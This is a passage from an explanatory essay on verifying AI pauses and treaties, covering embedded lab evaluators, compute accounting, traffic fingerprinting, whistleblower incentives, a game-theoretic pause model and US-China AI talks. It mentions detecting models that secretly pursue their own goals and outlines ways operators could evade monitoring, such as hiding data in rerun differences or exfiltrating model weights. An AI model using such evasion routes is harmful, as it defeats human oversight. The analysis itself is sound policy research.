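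The terms of METR's embedded team at Anthropic address some of these objections. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company has no veto over what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The team has no access to customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the models' architecture. These limits shouldn't stop it from finding out whether a training run is under way.

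### Rules without a penalty

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed an auditor after a bad report would damage its reputation but break no law. The expected loss from being caught is therefore probably small, as in the last row of the earlier table on deterrence.

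Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. A legal requirement would give evaluators more leverage, because a company could no longer respond to a dispute by withdrawing its invitation.

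Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested instead that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would want to find faults, so their failure to find any would be stronger evidence than the same result from a paid consultant, just as a rival officer's admission that the garrison had left was stronger evidence than the mayor's. But rivals would also want to learn one another's secrets and delay one another's products.

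### Could an evaluator confirm a pause?

Testing a finished model does little to verify a pause, because its answers don't show when its training stopped. An evaluator has to examine the training itself. Apollo Research proposes that third parties carry out what it calls training-run assessments, or verify developers' safety claims about their own runs. The assessors would look at saved versions of the model from different stages of training, at the data and reward signals, and at how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo's main aim is to detect models that secretly pursue their own goals. It also intends to offer these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

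The same records would help check a pause. If a company saves a version of its model at regular intervals, the series should end when training stops and start again when it resumes. An embedded evaluator could compare the dates with the announcement, look at which jobs are running on the company's chips, and ask an engineer why a job labelled "fine-tuning" is so large. An evaluator who was there before the pause would also have a baseline, as UNIFIL did when it checked positions it had known for years. Researchers from METR and Redwood were at OpenAI for parts of summer 2026 to study its monitoring and the July incident, not to check whether training had stopped.

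Even a well-placed evaluator sees only the systems the company shows. The records an evaluator receives might not reveal a run in a data centre rented under another firm's name, and finding it would take checks on the chips themselves. Someone also has to check later that reported problems were fixed. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

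## Checking limits on AI computing, research and weapons

Evaluators invited by a company see only what it shows them, and a rival government will want more than that. If the United States and China each promised to stop training AI models above an agreed size, neither would take the other's word for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. No state has signed such an agreement yet, so researchers have designs, estimates and models but almost no field results.

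### How small a hidden site could be

Suppose a country hides 10,000 AI chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they would do

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The hidden site would break that ban in three days. In 12 days it would match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a site with 1,000 chips would pass the 10^24 limit in 29 days.

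If a country owned a million chips, inspectors could account for 99% of them and still miss 10,000. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, at 15%. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would still be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its compute.

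The proposed treaty would therefore ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of that speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

That rule works less well if people can link many small sites. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a model called Covenant 72B, which about 20 participants trained together, each using eight chips newer than the H100. By a common rule of thumb, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the proposed limit.

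Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a verifier could record new ones as they are produced. Chips already sold are harder to track, because someone has to find them to establish a starting count.

### Six ways of looking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle show compliance on its own. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months.

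| Layer | What it examines | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | The chip's design, its maker and its protection against tampering | Some features are common, but this use poses unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Tapping devices that both sides have vetted | Some versions could fit existing chips, while the strongest need new hardware |
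| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs, plus reruns of declared work | The sensors, and a separate set of computers for the reruns | Could fit existing chips, but the sensors and analysis need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | That enough insiders know and will talk | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Staff's answers and any inconsistencies | That interviewers can spot a lie | Has precedents, with unclear effectiveness |
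| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer systems | The verifying state's own agencies | Has precedents, but other states can't easily check the findings |

The sensors would support compute accounting. The operator lists everything its chips did, the verifier reruns a sample of that work, and the two sides compare the total with what the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 690,000 chip-hours, nearly 10% of that total, so the operator must account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours before the verifier can rule out such a run. If the operator could spread the run over ten months, it would have to account for about 99%.

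The personnel-based layers may be less independent than they seem. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. But a government can reduce all three chances together by picking a small, loyal staff and housing them on a military base.

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the technical methods they surveyed would need years of research. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. Engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips enough to block the large data flows of ordinary training while still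 letting text through. Scher and Thiergart judge that this would likely need only minor changes to existing technology.

It also calls whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", while Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work. The more cautious judgment fits the arms-control cases better, because South Africa and Iraq both hid weapons work for years even though the people doing it could have talked.

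Some of these methods could also be misused. A chip that reports its activity to a foreign inspector might leak secrets, and one that a foreign government can switch off gives that government a way to harm the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A state that intends to comply could still refuse these methods for the reasons Coe and Vaynman gave about armies.

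### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Both sides have to trust the same network tap, a problem Britain and Norway also faced when they built their warhead detector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around it.

The proposed device would sit on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the data passing through, which are short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. Later, the verifier could pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator would send that data to a secure facility, which would check that it matched the hash and came from the declared work, without showing it to the verifier.

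Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the light in the cable, so the operator could confirm that nothing except hashes reached the verifier. When the device needed random numbers, both sides would help generate them, so neither could use them to send a hidden message.

The verifier would need to examine relatively few records. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If it misreports one in 10,000, the chance falls to 27%. The operator also can't prepare for the check, as the army in Tolvar could for a visitor, because it hands over the hashes before it learns which ones the verifier has picked.

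Nobody has built the device yet. The only test Cankaya and colleagues mention is a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. They point out that Google has processed traffic at 37 gigabits a second on a single server, so speed may not be the main obstacle. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and acknowledge that the design still needs "empirical validation".

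They also calculated how much information an operator could still leak. An AI model's answers can vary slightly when someone reruns the same request, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods of making reruns match exactly would reduce the leak.

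The device is meant to catch forbidden results leaving a data centre, not forbidden work inside it. It also depends on inspectors having found every cable and watching the building for other ways to communicate. Like the UN observers who counted Cuban soldiers at Angola's ports, it can check only the exits where it is placed.

### Approved models or training itself

If two governments agreed to halt training but let companies keep serving customers with existing models, they could put those models on an approved list and check that the declared chips run nothing else. Amodo, an organization that promotes this technology, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is possible to prove, for example, that some compute "is only being used for inference and not training". A verifier would record a server's inputs and outputs, rerun a sample of the inputs on the approved model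 and compare the outputs. This method is attractive because the verifier doesn't have to understand anyone's training methods and customers keep their service.

The essay on slowing AI training argues that existing prototypes of such checks would probably fail. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the same kind of computing as answering customers. So a check that looks for heavy communication between chips could miss a large part of modern training.

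The essay's author would be confident in the method only if verifiers could do at least one of three things.

- Account for more than 95% of the computing work or memory on the declared chips.
- Erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Rerun outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of them could carry hidden data.

Current prototypes leave about 1% for hidden data, a hundred times too much. When the author first wrote the essay, he or she knew of no demonstration of any of the three. After talking with more people in the field, the author added a note that developing them at short notice now looks feasible and that someone will probably build prototypes of some of them within months. This forecast is informed, but it can't replace testing them against people trying to cheat.

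Other researchers want to check more than whether chips are training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse measures, such as a model's total training compute or the share of compute spent on training, would not be enough to stop a determined cheat. Governments may also want rules about how companies train. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples, including a rule that companies must give an independent body a sealed fingerprint of every saved version of a model. To check that companies follow such a rule, the verifier has to examine the training itself.

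Checks on AI training would be harder to accept if they meant handing over the training data and code. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that a company could use cryptography to prove facts about a training run without revealing the run itself. They note that governments now rely on companies' own reports to enforce compute thresholds. Engineers would still have to show that such proofs are fast and cheap enough for the largest models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to compare ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

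The better method probably depends on what was promised. For a complete halt, checking for approved models is simpler and exposes fewer secrets. If the agreement allows some training below a limit or under safety rules, a verifier has to tell permitted training from forbidden training, and can't do that with a list of approved models. Neither method can find undeclared chips.

### Research that needs few chips

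A halt on large training runs would not stop research into getting more out of small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on such research, but does not decide what the ban should cover.

He cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is too little to detect and below the 16-chip limit that Scher and his colleagues had proposed for unmonitored sites, so this research could have gone ahead without breaking their rule.

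Researchers still need more compute to find out which ideas work at full scale, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. These researchers are also fairly easy to list. Scher estimates that those who matter number in the tens of thousands, though the figure could be far higher or lower depending on who is included. AI systems may soon do much of this work themselves, and they would be harder to track than scientists because a government can copy them and run them in a basement.

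Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight concern secret projects and include intelligence gathering, search warrants, interviews and sting operations. Twelve, such as code reviews and resident auditors, concern organizations that have declared themselves. Five would check how declared chips are used, and three would limit the spread of AI systems and methods that could help with the research. He says five of the 28 don't verify anything in the usual sense. In one of these, leaders would publicly announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence.

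Several of the mechanisms have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes placing auditors in AI companies in the same way. These auditors would resemble the embedded evaluators at Anthropic, except that a treaty body would choose them.

He also suggests that a company could submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each saying that no banned research is going on. Five statements may be little better evidence than one if the employees all depend on the same chief executive for their jobs. But each additional signer would risk punishment if the statement were false, which could make a cover-up harder to organize.

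Scher expects that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The estimate also depends on researchers fearing prosecution, and a government would not prosecute scientists for working on its own secret project.

### Whistleblowers under a treaty

For that kind of project, a treaty would have to give insiders a reason to report their own government. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's staff, if 200 people each had a 0.05% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one of them did would be only about 10%. If protection and rewards raised each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 63%.

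Scher proposes anonymous channels, payment, and asylum for the whistleblower's family as well. He models the payments on an American programme that gives people who report financial offences 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Because the money comes from penalties, a false report normally earns nothing.

Offering informants asylum is riskier, because somebody who wants to leave a country could invent a secret laboratory there. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball told such a story. A treaty body could reduce the risk of acting on false reports by asking for details it can test, such as the address of the site, the number of chips or the name of the supplier, and by sending inspectors before it accuses anyone. Some random inspections would help protect informants by making it harder to tell which visits followed a tip, like the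 monitors' extra trips to the quarry outside Tolvar.

### How long a pause could hold

Even good monitoring may become inadequate during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one of which is ahead in AI. Both stop improving their models for three years but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. A country that cheats later in the pause therefore has more compute to cheat with.

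In his example, the lagging country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Catching up takes 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the other country catches up.

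Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it and restarts its own work. By the earlier formula for inspections, the chance of being caught must be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, to deter cheating. As the time available shrinks, keeping the chance that high costs more. Each country will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than the 1.5 gained by avoiding a race. In the example, the required monitoring becomes too expensive once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

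| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes two months after discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

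Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Gan's simulation suggests that it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by 32%, and he applies the same cut to the risk in the agreement. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because only about four months of the pause remain, too few for the follower to catch up. The figure therefore doesn't mark the point at which cooperation fails.

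Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. His monitors never raise a false alarm. He also assumes that the leader would always need 12 months of cheating to gain a decisive advantage, and that the follower would win something decisive just by overtaking the leader. In his own simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first. When he replaces the risks he chose with the much higher ones from his main simulation, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

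A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that weighs losses and gains as the model assumes, but it also leaves a cheat a 68% chance of success, and few governments would feel safe relying on it. The monitoring cost includes only resources, not any secrets that inspectors learn.

The direction of the result is easier to trust than the dates. If compute keeps growing, a country's visible lead can stay the same while the time it has to respond gets shorter. Negotiators could plan for this by tightening monitoring over time or setting an earlier restart date. They could also limit the growth in compute, which shortens the response time in Gan's model.

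### Software limits in weapons

Military promises about AI can be even harder to check, because they may concern only a few lines of software. Suppose two armies agree that their drones may attack only after a person has approved the target. A drone that obeys the rule and one that doesn't can have the same camera, radio and explosives. An army could also replace the software hours after an inspector has read it. Someone who watches an attack can see the drone dive but can't tell whether a person approved the target.

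Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed records instead. For each attack, the army would record what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a hash of that record with an international body. If somebody later questioned the attack, investigators could ask for the record and compare it with the hash. Until then, the army could keep its methods secret, much as a data centre could keep its data secret under the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues.

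A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the record since the army lodged it, but the army could still have invented an operator's order or left out an attack before then. Local people could help investigators find omitted attacks. If residents find drone wreckage in a street on a day for which the army has lodged no record, investigators have a specific incident to ask about, even if nobody in the street knows how the drone chose its target.

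The best-known promise in this area has no system for checking it. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a broader promise. A country could use AI to warn of an attack or recommend a response and still say that a human made the decision. The two governments set up no inspections, and neither could tell from a satellite image how much the other's officers relied on a computer's advice.

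Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group has mainly discussed which weapons to restrict and how much control people should keep over them. Governments would need to settle those questions before anyone could verify an agreement, because an inspector can't check for "human control" until the parties have defined it. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a strict rule.

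### What the United States and China are discussing

The first official US-China talks on the dangers of AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

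The two governments tried again in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's announcement. Both say the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The commitments are almost identical, except that the American version uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage mentions verification.

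In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had been established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command. In the reported remarks, he did not mention verification either. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting Bessent's remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations.

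Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also expected the US and China to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to reach a wider agreement on governing AI. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

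A warning through such a channel would usually be credible, because a government gains little by inventing an accident of its own. The lack of a warning would be only weak evidence that no accident had happened, since the government might have decided not to report it or the company responsible might not have told the government.
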